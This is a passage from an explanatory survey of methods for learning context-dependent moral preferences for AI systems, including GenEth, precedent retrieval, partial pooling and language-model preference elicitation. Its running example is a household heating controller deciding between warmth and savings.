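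A drawback is that each precedent covers few new cases. Suppose six factors could favour heating and six could favour sharing, and the precedent had three of each. In the result model, the precedent settles only 1 in 64 of the possible combinations, because a new dilemma must include all three of its heating factors and no sharing factors that it lacked. If one of the heating factors was reason enough, the precedent settles 1 in 16. Asking the family for its reason could therefore avoid many later questions, but QSOM-MORL doesn't record one.

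The same rule can reveal that two stored answers conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* resolves such conflicts between court decisions using their dates and the rank of each court. A household controller has no ranks to compare, but it could follow the more recent answer or ask which one still holds.

### Deriving a principle from judged cases

GenEth, a program by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, derives a general principle from a set of precedents. Their 2014 paper, *GenEth*, illustrates this with the question of whether a car should take control from its driver. For each case, an ethicist lists the relevant duties, such as staying in lane, rates in whole numbers how far each option satisfies or violates them, and says which option is right. GenEth then subtracts the wrong option's numbers from the right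 option's.

In one case, an object is ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. The car should leave the driver alone rather than take over. Both options score the same on avoiding a collision and on staying in lane, but leaving the driver alone scores 1 for respecting the driver's autonomy and taking over scores −1, so the differences are (0, 0, 2). In another case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane for no visible reason, and the car should take over. Taking over improves lane-keeping but reduces autonomy, so the differences are (0, 2, −2).

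GenEth starts with a principle so loose that it accepts every choice, right or wrong, and tightens it until it accepts all the right choices and none of the wrong ones. After these two cases, it prefers one option to another if either of these conditions holds:

- The lane-keeping difference is at least 1.
- The lane-keeping and autonomy differences are both at least −1.

A clear improvement in lane-keeping is now enough to justify taking over, however much it reduces autonomy.

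GenEth is particularly useful when two cases look the same but have opposite answers. It rejects the contradiction, so the ethicist must correct an answer, add a feature that separates the cases, or describe an existing feature in finer degrees. This could help the family whose controller cannot represent a sick child. If the family chose warmth on Monday and savings on a seemingly identical Thursday, the program could prompt them to say what was different and add illness to its list of features.

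The family might also have changed its mind or made a slip. GenEth can't use inconsistent data as it stands, so someone would have to sort out the slips. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit raise this problem and add that people must pick GenEth's features by hand and rate each one on a coarse scale. They propose instead to estimate numerical weights for reasons from judged cases. With 50 considerations, their method was still at least 90% accurate on new cases when they replaced up to 40% of the training answers with random ones. But they generated all the cases by computer, and giving every consideration the same weight was 62% to 73% accurate.

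A principle that fits every training case can also fail when a new conflict arises. GenEth learned a principle from six driving cases. An option is preferable under one clause of this principle if it improves lane-keeping by at least 1, and under another if it improves the prevention of harm by at least 1. Suppose the car can avoid a pedestrian only by leaving its lane. Each option is then preferable to the other, staying in lane under the first clause and swerving under the second. None of the six cases involved a conflict between these duties. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases can't cover every interaction. A program could at least check for such contradictions and ask a person when it finds one.

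To test GenEth, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 questions about driving, search and rescue, reminding patients to take medication, and reconsidering treatment. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. One of them worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that person, agreement was 95 of 112, or 85%. But 60% of the questions were cases from GenEth's training. Agreement on those shows that other ethicists share the judgements used in training, but it doesn't show that a principle learned from them extends to new dilemmas.

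### Finding the relevant precedents

A program with thousands of past decisions needs a quick way to find the relevant ones. In *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023), the program first retrieves the 15 past cases whose wording is closest to the new one, using a language model's numerical representation of the text. A person or a language model then marks each case as a precedent or as one that doesn't apply because of a critical difference. Finally, the program combines the outcomes of the precedents into a decision.

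Chen and Zhang tested this with 95 participants on two tasks, deciding whether to remove comments from three Reddit communities and rating how toxic posts seem to two groups of people. In four of the five groups, decisions based on precedent matched the group's judgements significantly more often than decisions based on written guidelines. The difference was 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points when people did the marking and 20.8 to 32.9 points when a language model did.

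Participants also made their own final decisions after reviewing the retrieved cases. In those four groups, these decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made with the guidelines. The improvement therefore came from having to follow the cases they had marked, rather than just seeing similar ones. In the fifth group, which judged a Reddit community with more lenient moderation, only the participants' own final decisions were significantly more accurate than those made with the guidelines.

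The retrieval results show why similar wording can't justify reuse. When the program retrieved only a few cases, sometimes none of them had the right outcome, so even a perfect choice of precedent would have given the wrong decision. The marking step is meant to correct for this, but it is partly circular. Chen and Zhang define a precedent as a case that supports a similar decision and falls on the same side of the decision boundary as the new case, so the person marking the cases already needs some idea of the answer to recognise one.

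Language models may follow precedents too readily. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports tests of three models on refund, warranty and claim requests. In close calls, the models' decisions shifted towards the recorded outcomes of similar precedents, whether or not those outcomes were correct. The facts of the precedents shifted decisions in the opposite direction in the two models tested for this effect. Models may also struggle with complicated cases. In experiments with synthetic credit card applications, *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) found that language models could reason from past cases with a few factors but had more trouble as the number of factors grew.

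### Asking which situations are alike

People may be able to tell that two situations are alike without being able to explain why. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, show a person three trajectories of a robot and ask which two are most similar. A neural network converts each trajectory into a short list of numbers, called a *representation*, and training moves similar trajectories closer together. For each answer, training tries to reduce this penalty:

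penalty = max(distance within the similar pair − distance to the odd one out + margin, 0)

Suppose the margin is 1 and the similar pair is 2 apart. If the odd one out is 5 away, the penalty is 0 and the network needs no change. If it is only 2.5 away, the penalty is 0.5, so training moves it further away or brings the pair closer together.

The program uses the answers to learn which features matter, then asks people to choose between pairs of trajectories and fits a score to their choices with the Bradley–Terry model. It doesn't assume that people want the same thing in similar situations. For example, someone might want a robot to carry a favourite mug close to the table, in case it slips, but to stay well away from the table when a steaming meal makes it hard for the robot to see. Distance from the table matters in both situations, but the person's preference about it changes.

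In simulations, Bobu and colleagues varied the number of similarity questions from 100 to 1,000. With 1,000, their method predicted new preferences better than every alternative they tried, including methods that learned the features from preference questions. In the more complicated simulation, which had a robot arm, it did no better than an untrained network when given only 100 questions.

They then recruited 10 people, most with a technical background, who each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions about the robot arm. The representation learned from everyone's similarity answers was about twice as good as an untrained network at predicting the two features that mattered, the robot's distances from the table and from a laptop. It also led to significantly better predictions of people's preferences (p = 0.025). The improvement was still significant when the researchers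 predicted each person's preferences using a representation learned only from the other nine (p = 0.043), but the effect was much smaller than in the simulations.

This is encouraging for a household because it suggests that other people could answer most of the similarity questions. But the researchers had told participants about the two features beforehand, which they admit almost "engineered" how people saw the task, and none of the questions involved a moral dilemma.

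Some participants also struggled when one pair of trajectories was similar in distance from the table and another in distance from the laptop. To decide which pair was more alike, they had to decide which distance mattered more. The winter nights on the controller's map raise the same difficulty, because which night is nearest depends on how much a difference of an hour matters compared with a difference of a degree. Answers to similarity questions may therefore depend on the preferences that the questions were supposed to leave out.

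### Reusing an answer before knowing it

All of these methods leave a gap between finding that two dilemmas are similar and knowing that the person would decide them the same way:

| Method | What "similar" means | Why the person might still decide differently |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval by wording | The descriptions are alike | One changed detail matters a lot |
| Peterson's map | The same principle applies | The principle doesn't determine the action |
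| Result model of precedent | The new case is at least as strong for the same decision | The list omits a factor, or a factor changes sides |
| GenEth | The same clause of the principle covers both | The new case has a conflict that the training cases lacked |
| SIRL | The features that matter are alike | The person weighs those features differently now |

One proposed way to narrow the gap is to collect judgements on cases that differ in the details most likely to change the answer. Feng and colleagues started with 33 questions that people might ask an AI system about the law, and held six workshops in which 20 legal experts identified what would affect their judgement. GPT-4, a language model, then wrote variations. In one set, a company that makes mobile games sells its users' data, and the versions differ mainly in whether its advertisers collect data too and whether they share it with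 the company. The versions are worded almost identically, but a lawyer might treat them very differently. Members of the public then judge which kinds of response are appropriate for each version.

A controller could do something similar by varying one of the family's own dilemmas. Suppose the family chooses warmth when the battery is at 10% and savings when it is at 50%. The controller could ask about 30%, then about the middle of whichever half contains the change in choice. Three questions would narrow the range from 40 percentage points to 5. Answering them is easier than guessing the limits from a single case, as users of QSOM-MORL have to do, and the questions target the point where the decision changes. But that point may be different on a colder night, and checking every combination of conditions would take far too many questions.

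Peterson's approach can show when a dilemma is borderline. If each principle has several paradigm cases, a program can redraw the map repeatedly, using a different selection of cases each time. If a new dilemma falls in the same region on nearly every map, its classification is fairly secure. If it moves between regions, the program should ask. Similarly, the controller in the winter nights example could try several plausible scales for time and ask whenever they lead to different decisions.

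For similarity questions, Bobu and colleagues suggest building the representation gradually. The program would base each new question on its current estimate of which features matter, so that fewer irrelevant differences confuse people. Even if this works, the list of features would be the safest thing for a controller to carry over from one dilemma to another. It would still need to ask how the family weighs those features in the new situation, but it could probably ask fewer questions.

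## Letting the weights vary with the situation

If a family answers differently in different contexts, its controller can either store separate weights for each context or keep a single set and look for facts that explain the difference. Moral philosophers have long argued about a similar choice. Some hold that a consideration such as honesty always counts in the same direction, and others that its force depends on the rest of the situation.

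### The case against fixed weights

In a weighted sum, if two options differ on only one objective, the gap between their totals is the size of that difference multiplied by that objective's weight, whatever the values of the other objectives. The same difference therefore has to matter equally in every case.

The philosopher James Rachels relied on a similar idea when he compared two men who each stand to gain if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, but his cousin slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Jones only lets his cousin die, yet he seems no better than Smith. Rachels concluded that killing isn't worse in itself than letting someone die, and that typical killings are worse only because of other factors.

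The philosopher Shelly Kagan rejects this inference in *The additive fallacy* (1988). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, the inference depends on the claim that a morally relevant factor makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan traces this claim to the *Additive Assumption*, the view that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its factors.

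Kagan objects that another pair of cases can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose a driver is rushing to save five people from drowning. In one version, the driver passes someone who will die without help. In the other, that person is lying on the only road, and the driver can reach the five only by running the person over. Here killing seems far worse than letting die. If Rachels's pair proved that killing is no worse, this pair would prove that it is worse, so the inference can't be valid. Kagan also asks why the factors should add up, instead of multiplying or combining in some other way.

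Some invented scores for how bad each act is show the problem for a weighted sum:

| Situation | Letting die | Killing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| For an inheritance | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| On the way to save five others | 10 | 80 | 70 |

No single weight on killing fits both rows. A defender of adding could reply that Smith is slightly worse than Jones, but both are so appalling that nobody notices the difference. The factors might then add up on a different scale, just as taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. But changing the scale cannot help if a factor makes no difference at all in one case and a real difference in another, or if its effect changes direction.

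Jonathan Dancy argues for *holism about reasons*, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or count against an action, in another. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism*, gives the example of telling the truth, which is generally good, but not when someone willingly tells a Gestapo agent the truth, even about something as trivial as the time of day. Dancy also mentions games that require lying, where the fact that a statement is a lie is no reason against making it. Honesty would need a positive weight in ordinary conversation, zero weight in the game and a negative weight with the agent.

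### Finer descriptions and default reasons

One reply is that these examples describe the reasons too coarsely. Perhaps what matters is respecting people who are entitled to the truth and not helping persecutors, and each of these always counts in the same direction. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, similarly objects that Dancy's examples involve reasons that are not ultimate. He finds it hard to see how some other reasons could vary. For instance, causing an animal to suffer always seems to count against an action.

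This reply works well for many household decisions. Turning up the heating is good in January and bad in July, but the reversal disappears if the controller scores comfort instead of heating. But after any surprising answer, a designer can keep the weights fixed by inventing a more specific feature. Eventually each feature applies to a single case, and the weights fit every past answer without helping to predict new ones. A finer description is worth adding only if it also helps to predict later answers.

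*Weak particularism* is a middle position, which holds that some considerations change direction while others never do. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity points out that weak particularists can't just appeal to holism about all reasons, because they accept that some reasons are fixed. They need to explain why those reasons are different. A designer needs a similar explanation before deciding which weights the controller may change.

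The other reply treats some considerations as *default reasons*, which count unless something in the situation defeats them. Honesty would count in favour of an action by default, and the case of the Gestapo agent would be an exception. If anything can be a reason in a suitable context, cruelty seems to have no more special standing than the colour of someone's shoes, and some of Dancy's fellow particularists use default reasons to avoid this result. *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that almost every way of distinguishing default reasons from other reasons is either implausible or fails to solve this problem.

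A defeated reason is different from one that other reasons outweigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes W.D. Ross's more moderate view from 1930, in which *prima facie duties* such as gratitude always count to some extent, even when they don't settle what to do. A controller could test for the difference. If the family refuses to let the house cool to save 5 euros when a child is ill, but would agree to save 50, the saving still counted and something else outweighed it. If no amount would change their minds, the illness may have defeated the saving as a reason altogether.

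### How many numbers the controller has to learn

These views lead to different models. Suppose the controller has four objectives and observes five yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a child is ill or the night is freezing.

| View | Model | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons are fixed once described finely enough | One weight per objective, with better features | 4, plus whatever the features need |
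| Reasons count by default | One weight per objective, plus exceptions | 4, plus the exceptions |
| Factors affect each other's importance | Each condition can change each weight | 4 + (4 × 5) = 24 |
| Every combination may be different | Separate weights for each combination | 4 × 2⁵ = 128 |

In the third model, an *interaction term* lets a condition change the effect of an objective. For the family whose weight on well-being rose from 0.5 to 0.8 when its child was ill, the formula would be:

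weight on well-being = 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 if a child is ill, otherwise 0)

This approach needs far fewer answers than learning 128 separate weights, but it assumes that each condition changes the weight independently of the others. If a freezing night also added 0.3, a sick child on a freezing night would raise the weight to 1.1. The designer would then have to cap the weight or learn another number for that combination.

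None of these models helps when the controller doesn't observe the condition. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such a condition *hidden context* and argues that ordinary preference learning silently averages over it. Suppose the child is ill on one night in five and the controller can't tell. The average weight on well-being is then 0.56. With the plans from the earlier mild-night example, letting the house cool scores about 0.79 and heating it scores 0.68, so the controller would let the house cool every night. That would be the wrong choice only on the one night in five when the child is ill.

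### Partial pooling

Separate weights fit each context well if the family has answered many questions about it, but they mostly reflect chance if there are only a few answers. Fixed weights use every answer but ignore real differences between contexts. *Partial pooling* is a statistical compromise between the two that relies more on a context's own answers as they accumulate.

Suppose that after each dilemma the family marks a scale from −1, where only the bill matters, to 1, where only warmth matters. Its marks average 0.6 across all contexts but 0.2 on weekday afternoons. The estimate for weekday afternoons is:

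estimate = λ × (this context's own average) + (1 − λ) × (overall average)

λ = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ² ÷ n)

The symbols mean the following:

- λ (lambda) is the share of the estimate that comes from the context's own average, between 0 and 1.
- n is the number of answers the family has given in this context.
- σ² (sigma squared) is the variance of single answers around the true average for their context. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a large σ² means that the family answers inconsistently within a context.
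- τ² (tau squared) is the variance of the contexts' true averages around the overall average. A large τ² means that the family's preferences really do change from one context to another.

Take τ² = 0.04 and σ² = 0.36. After three answers, σ² ÷ n is 0.12, so λ is 0.04 ÷ 0.16 = 0.25. The estimate is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5. If the average for weekday afternoons stays at 0.2 as more answers come in, the estimate gradually approaches it:

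| Answers in this context | σ² ÷ n | λ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 27 | 0.013 | 0.75 | 0.3 |

The pooled estimate has a lower expected squared error than either average alone. With three answers, the error is 0.03, compared with 0.12 for the context's own average and 0.04 for the overall average. This assumes that the controller has accurate values for the overall average and both variances.

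If τ² is zero, λ is zero and the controller uses the same weights everywhere. If τ² is very large, λ is close to 1 and each context gets its own weights. How much the weights should vary therefore depends partly on the particular family, and the family's answers can help determine it. It also depends on how consistent those answers are. If σ² were 0.04 instead of 0.36, three answers would be as informative as 27 are here.

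Estimating τ² requires several answers in each of several contexts, so the controller in a new household would have to use a guess or an estimate from other households. Partial pooling can also do harm in a rare context where the family's preferences really are different. If the family gives three answers while a child is ill, the formula pulls the estimate towards their preferences on ordinary nights, even if all three answers are the same. A designer could treat illness as a separate condition, or pool only contexts that the family regards as similar.

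The controller should also track how uncertain its estimate is. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) describes a model trained to predict a distribution of preferences from the context instead of a single estimate. A cautious controller could use such a distribution to avoid plans that would be terrible under some plausible weights.

### Weights that follow recent events

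*Learning What Matters Now*, a machine-learning paper by Cao, Quan and colleagues (ICLR 2026), describes a program that revises its own weights as it acts. The paper illustrates its method, *Dynamic Preference Inference*, with a person queueing for food. At first the person gives morality a weight of 0.8 and energy 0.2, and waits. Later the weights are equal. When time has almost run out, morality has fallen to 0.3 and energy has risen to 0.7, and the person cuts in line.

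At each step, the program does the following:

1. A neural network reads the most recent observations and produces a distribution over possible weights.
2. The program draws several sets of weights from it.
3. For each set, it predicts the long-run reward on every objective and calculates the weighted total.
4. It adopts the weights with the highest total and chooses an action that suits them.

During training, a penalty keeps the distribution close to equal weights unless the evidence for a change is strong. This resembles partial pooling, although the program starts from a fixed assumption rather than an average of people's answers.

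Cao and colleagues tested the method in simulations where conditions change suddenly. In the queue, the program got its food in 40% of attempts, compared with 25% for the best competing method in the main comparison and 17% for random actions. In a maze with shifting deadlines, hazards and energy costs, it reached the goal in 59% of attempts, while none of those competing methods did so in more than about 1%.

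No people took part, and the program wasn't designed to learn any user's preferences. It treats weights as more plausible when they give a higher weighted total of predicted rewards. Suppose the predicted rewards are 2 for morality and 8 for energy. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a total of 3.2, and weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give 6.2, so the program favours the second pair. It therefore tends to give more weight to whatever it can currently do well. Another part of the training deliberately discourages it from giving weight to objectives that are out of reach.

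This is a poor way to represent someone's ethics, though it may be a sensible way to get through a maze. A household controller that worked like this might put less weight on the neighbours just when helping them became difficult. Cao and colleagues themselves describe the person in the queue as rationalising the decision to cut in. The person's priorities may not need to change, since fixed weights could produce the same behaviour if the energy score fell steeply as starvation approached.

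In *BECON*, Bui and Huynh (2026) address a problem closer to the household's. They assume that a user's stated preferences and safety limits may be outdated, noisy or incomplete, and their program uses recent history to estimate the current ones. They too tested it on control tasks.

### Weights from rules in plain language

A person could instead tell the machine when its priorities should change. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns remarks such as "Please keep clear of my path around me!" into weights for a mobile robot's objectives.

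First, a vision model records the type of room, the lighting, nearby objects and whether anyone is present. A language model then turns the person's remark into a written rule with conditions, such as keeping further from people in a supermarket. It can add the rule to a stored list, modify an existing rule, or delete one that conflicts with the new remark. Finally, another language model uses the current scene and the relevant rules to set four weights between 0 and 1, for efficiency, distance from obstacles, distance from people, and speed. The program that steers the robot can use the new weights without further training. No rule may override reaching the destination or avoiding collisions.

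This is close to default reasons with exceptions, and people can read and edit the exceptions. The system also deals with conflicts between stored preferences, which QSOM-MORL left unresolved when contexts overlapped. But a language model decides which rule to delete, and Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that asking the user would be better.

In a test of the system, 24 people looked at pictures of rooms and described how they would want a robot to move. They then rated the resulting rules and explanations. On a seven-point scale, the better of two language models averaged 6.35 for how easy its rules were to interpret and 5.88 for how easy its explanations were to understand. The robot never acted on these people's preferences, so the ratings don't show whether they would have liked its behaviour.

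In separate trials, the researchers gave a real robot instructions in an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket, with five runs per condition. When they told it to stay away from people, its average distance from them rose from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in the office and from 1.42 to 2.01 metres in the kitchen. Instructions about one objective also affected others. Asking for an efficient route in the kitchen shortened the path but lowered the robot's average speed from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second.

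The system can also misread the context. The chosen image model identified the room correctly in 98.6% of test pictures but found only about 54% of the objects. Interpreting a scene and setting new weights took about 13 seconds in total. The robot keeps avoiding collisions during that time, but someone could enter and leave the room before the robot adjusts how much space to leave them.

"Context" can also refer to the user. In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024) give a language model a user's profile, a list of numbers describing how strongly that person holds each of several moral values. The model combines answers from other models, each trained to express one value. They scored the combined answers by how closely the wording matched reference answers and didn't test them with users. A household's priorities could change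 from night to night while its profile stayed the same, so it would need more than a profile of this kind.

### Fixed preferences, changing features

In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) turn the reply about finer descriptions into a working method. They argue that context often changes how much a feature matters without changing the preference behind it. For example, a robot can pass straight over a stove that is off but should keep its distance from a hot one, even though its owner cares about safety just as much in both cases.

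Their program learns *calibrated features*, which adjust each measurement to the situation before the weights apply. Suppose the owner's weights are 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for speed:

| Stove | Short route over the stove (safety, speed) | Detour (safety, speed) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | (1, 1), total 1.00 | (1, 0.5), total 0.80 | Short route |
| Hot | (0.2, 1), total 0.52 | (1, 0.5), total 0.80 | Detour |

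The weights stay the same, and only the safety score of the short route changes.

The program learns this adjustment from a person's comparisons of two situations. The person says in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove, or that the two are equally good. The program fits a Bradley–Terry model to these answers. In separate comparisons, the person then says which situation they prefer overall, and the program learns the weights from those answers.

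In simulations with a robot arm, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues gave each method 100 or 300 questions for learning how to represent the features. Their program then needed a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. With 5 to 10 preference questions, it was up to 15% more accurate. A household would still have to answer the feature questions once, but would then answer fewer questions for each new preference.

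The researchers also tested the method with 12 people, who each answered 100 questions about a robot's distance from a person and 100 about its distance from a stove. Participants then rated how well different versions of each calibrated feature matched what they wanted. They rated every version above the unadjusted feature. Ratings were significantly higher with 50 questions than with 25, but levelled off between 50 and 100. Participants rated what the program had learned, and the researchers didn't test whether it could predict new choices.

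People also differed in how context should matter. When they taught the robot how far to keep a utensil from a person depending on how sharp it was, six participants wanted roughly the same pattern, and the other six described five variations. For the stove, seven agreed and the other five each wanted something different. A controller could start from a common pattern, but it would have to adapt to each user.

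Asking about one feature at a time also helps to distinguish a changed feature from a changed weight, which isn't possible from a single decision. The parents of the sick child could say how much harm a cool bedroom does to the child, and separately how much they would pay to avoid that harm. If only the first answer changes when the child is ill, the parents' weights can stay the same.

An example from Szabo and Modgil shows how easily people mix up the two. Sally's digital assistant reminds her that she used to choose holidays with better-value hotels. She replies that sustainability matters more this time, because she will hardly be in the hotel. Szabo and Modgil treat this as a change in the weight she gives to different kinds of moral argument. But perhaps a good hotel is worth less to her on a trip when she will barely use it. In that case, the assistant should record the hours she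 expects to spend there and keep her weights the same.

### When the option that every theory prefers loses

Szabo and Modgil also show that adjusting weights for context can violate the *weak Pareto principle*. Under this principle, if every ethical theory ranks one option above another, the combined ranking should do the same.

The next example again uses the firefighting robot that can save either the insulin or the patient, but with two theories. Act utilitarianism requires calculating consequences every time, while two-level utilitarianism requires it only where there is no rule to follow. Both theories score saving the insulin higher than saving the patient, and their initial weights are 0.6 and 0.4.

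The robot has so little computing power that all its forecasts are unreliable, so they get a reliability factor of 0.1. The two-level theory's score for saving the patient comes from a rule, so its factor is 1. For each option, Szabo and Modgil multiply the weights by these factors and rescale them to add up to 1:

| Theory | Insulin: score | Insulin: weight | Patient: score | Patient: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
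| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

The robot saves the patient, although both theories prefer the insulin.

Szabo and Modgil compare this to *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. Suppose one university department admits 9 of 10 women and 72 of 90 men, and another admits 27 of 90 women and 2 of 10 men. Both departments admit women at a higher rate than men, 90% to 80% in the first and 30% to 20% in the second. But overall the university admits 74% of men and 36% of women, because most women applied to the department that rejects most people. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the robot's reversal exposes the limits of combining judgements without regard to context, and isn't a fault in their method.

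Their example is less convincing than the comparison suggests. If the robot used the same weights for both options, the insulin would lead by exactly 1, whatever the weights. Doubt about the insulin forecast doesn't lower the insulin's total, because both theories get a factor of 0.1 and the rescaling cancels it out. The total for the patient rises only because the theory that gave that option the lower score loses influence.

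The result also depends on where each theory's scale starts. Adding 3 to both of act utilitarianism's scores would leave its preference unchanged, but the insulin would then win by 4 to 3. If both options had the same weights, adding a constant would not change which one wins.

A household controller could make the same mistake if it chose weights separately for each plan. Suppose plan A scores 0.5 on well-being and 0.9 on equity, and plan B scores 0.4 and 0.8. Plan A is better on both. But if the controller weights well-being at 0.8 and equity at 0.2 for plan A, and the reverse for plan B, plan B scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. This could happen if the controller predicted how cold the house would be under each plan and then used the weights for that temperature. To avoid this, it should set the weights from the situation before the choice and apply the same weights to every plan.

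Szabo and Modgil's broader warning does apply when someone adds up results from different contexts. Suppose the controller spends 10 euros to warm the house by one degree while the child is ill, then declines to spend 2 euros on two degrees the next night, when everyone is well. The opposite choices would have given the family more total warmth for 8 euros less. The family may still have wanted both decisions, because one degree mattered far more on the first night, but someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the controller had wasted money.

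## Eliciting and extending moral preferences with language models

The parents of the sick child had no slider for their reason, but they could have explained it in a sentence. A language model could record that sentence and use it later. Instead of filling in a form with 22 sliders, the family would have a conversation:

1. The model asks about the family's preferences, basing each question on the earlier answers.
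2. It stores the questions and answers as text.
3. When a new dilemma arises, it reads the stored text and a description of the dilemma, and predicts what the family would decide.

This saves much of the work of defining contexts, since "only while our child is ill" is easy to say. It also removes a safeguard. QSOM-MORL has to ask the user when a dilemma falls outside every stored context, but a language model can make a prediction even if nothing the family said is relevant.

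### Five minutes of questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested this procedure with GPT-4. They called it *generative active task elicitation* (GATE) because the model writes its own questions, whereas active learning usually picks them from a fixed set. One of their three tasks was to learn when, if ever, a person thinks it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

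For this task they recruited 121 people and divided them into four groups. In three groups, GPT-4 questioned each person for five minutes. It asked one group to judge cases it had invented, such as stealing from a large company to feed a family. It asked another group yes-or-no questions, including whether theft is acceptable if you can afford the bread but the shop is closed. It asked the third group open-ended questions, such as how extreme hunger affects the ethics of stealing. Each person in the fourth group instead wrote a paragraph describing their views.

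Everyone then judged situations written by the researchers, and GPT-4 predicted each person's answers from their conversation or paragraph. Its score was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer, so if it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues measured how much this score improved on the one GPT-4 got without any information about the person, and gave more credit to methods that improved it sooner.

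All three kinds of questions led to significantly better predictions about stealing than no information, though the researchers show the size of the gain only in a chart. Yes-or-no questions did better than written paragraphs in every task, but the groups in the stealing task were too small to establish a significant difference. The study is good evidence that a model can learn something about a person's moral views from a short conversation, but not that this works better than asking the person to write them down.

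It does suggest why questions might help. People overestimated how much their paragraphs covered. Their average rating of their own coverage fell from 5.4 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale after they saw the test situations.

The test was fairly easy because every situation involved the same act. Participants could also look back at their conversations while judging the situations, which may have made their judgements more consistent with their earlier answers.

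Later researchers have trained models to ask better questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes STaR-GATE as a way of teaching models to seek more information when a task is ambiguous. Another method, *TO-GATE* (2025), penalises unhelpful questions during training and adds a program that summarises the answers. It achieved the best results on standard elicitation tasks, but with conversations that GPT-4 had generated to imitate people. When Li and colleagues had earlier tried simulating people, the simulations showed fairly accurately which methods would work best for recommending articles and checking email addresses, but not for moral judgements.

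*Beyond expert users* (2026) reports tests of five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a shopping task. All five chose well when they had a full description of the shopper's preferences, but none did as well when it had to discover them through conversation, even in a version of the task where clarifying questions could have uncovered them all. Moral dilemmas may be harder still, because people often haven't worked out their preferences before someone asks.

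The questions also depend on which model generates them. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) found in simulations that models differed in which information they prioritised. A model that rates fairness as more informative than cost might generate many questions about a family's neighbours and very few about its bills, so anything it inferred about the bills would be largely a guess.

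### Wiser values in a named context

A language model can ask people what they pay attention to when making decisions, instead of asking for the decisions themselves. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used this approach in a method called *moral graph elicitation*. They wanted to train a model on values that many people share, but a household could use the same kind of interview.

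The 500 participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and one from a person asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider when answering.

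If someone replied with a slogan, GPT-4 could ask about a choice they had made, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. It turned the answers into a *values card*, a short list of things to attend to when choosing. The cards make vague words more precise. For example, one card on honesty describes matching claims to the strength of the evidence, and another describes noticing how the listener could misinterpret one's words.

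The participants next compared values within a *context*, a short phrase such as "When advising someone in distress". GPT-4 wrote stories about a person who moved from one value to another in that context, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count a value as wiser if it clarifies what really mattered about the old one or balances it with other important values. If most people agreed that the new value was wiser, the program added an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows.

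The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% produced a card. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value had a fair position in the graph.

These are good results for an interview, but the participants had little control over the contexts. The researchers chose the three questions, and a language model wrote the contexts based on them. With QSOM-MORL, users set the boundaries of contexts themselves. A context written as a phrase also has no exact boundary, so a model has to decide later whether it applies. If a family's context is "when someone at home is ill", they might disagree with the model's decision on whether that includes a mild cold or a visiting grandfather with a bad hip.

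GPT-4's stories may also have influenced the comparisons. The researchers had it write each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. To test this, they could show some participants a story about moving from the first value to the second, and others an equally convincing story about the reverse. If most people in both groups saw a gain in wisdom, the arrows would reflect the writing more than the values.

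Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the cards apply beyond the question that produced them. They showed participants cards from their own question and from the other two, and asked which would be wise to use for their own question. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of the others. The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise. But the program had selected cards similar to the participant's own card, and very general cards would produce the same result. A card, like a principle on Peterson's map, also doesn't determine what to do.

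### Extending one person's judgements

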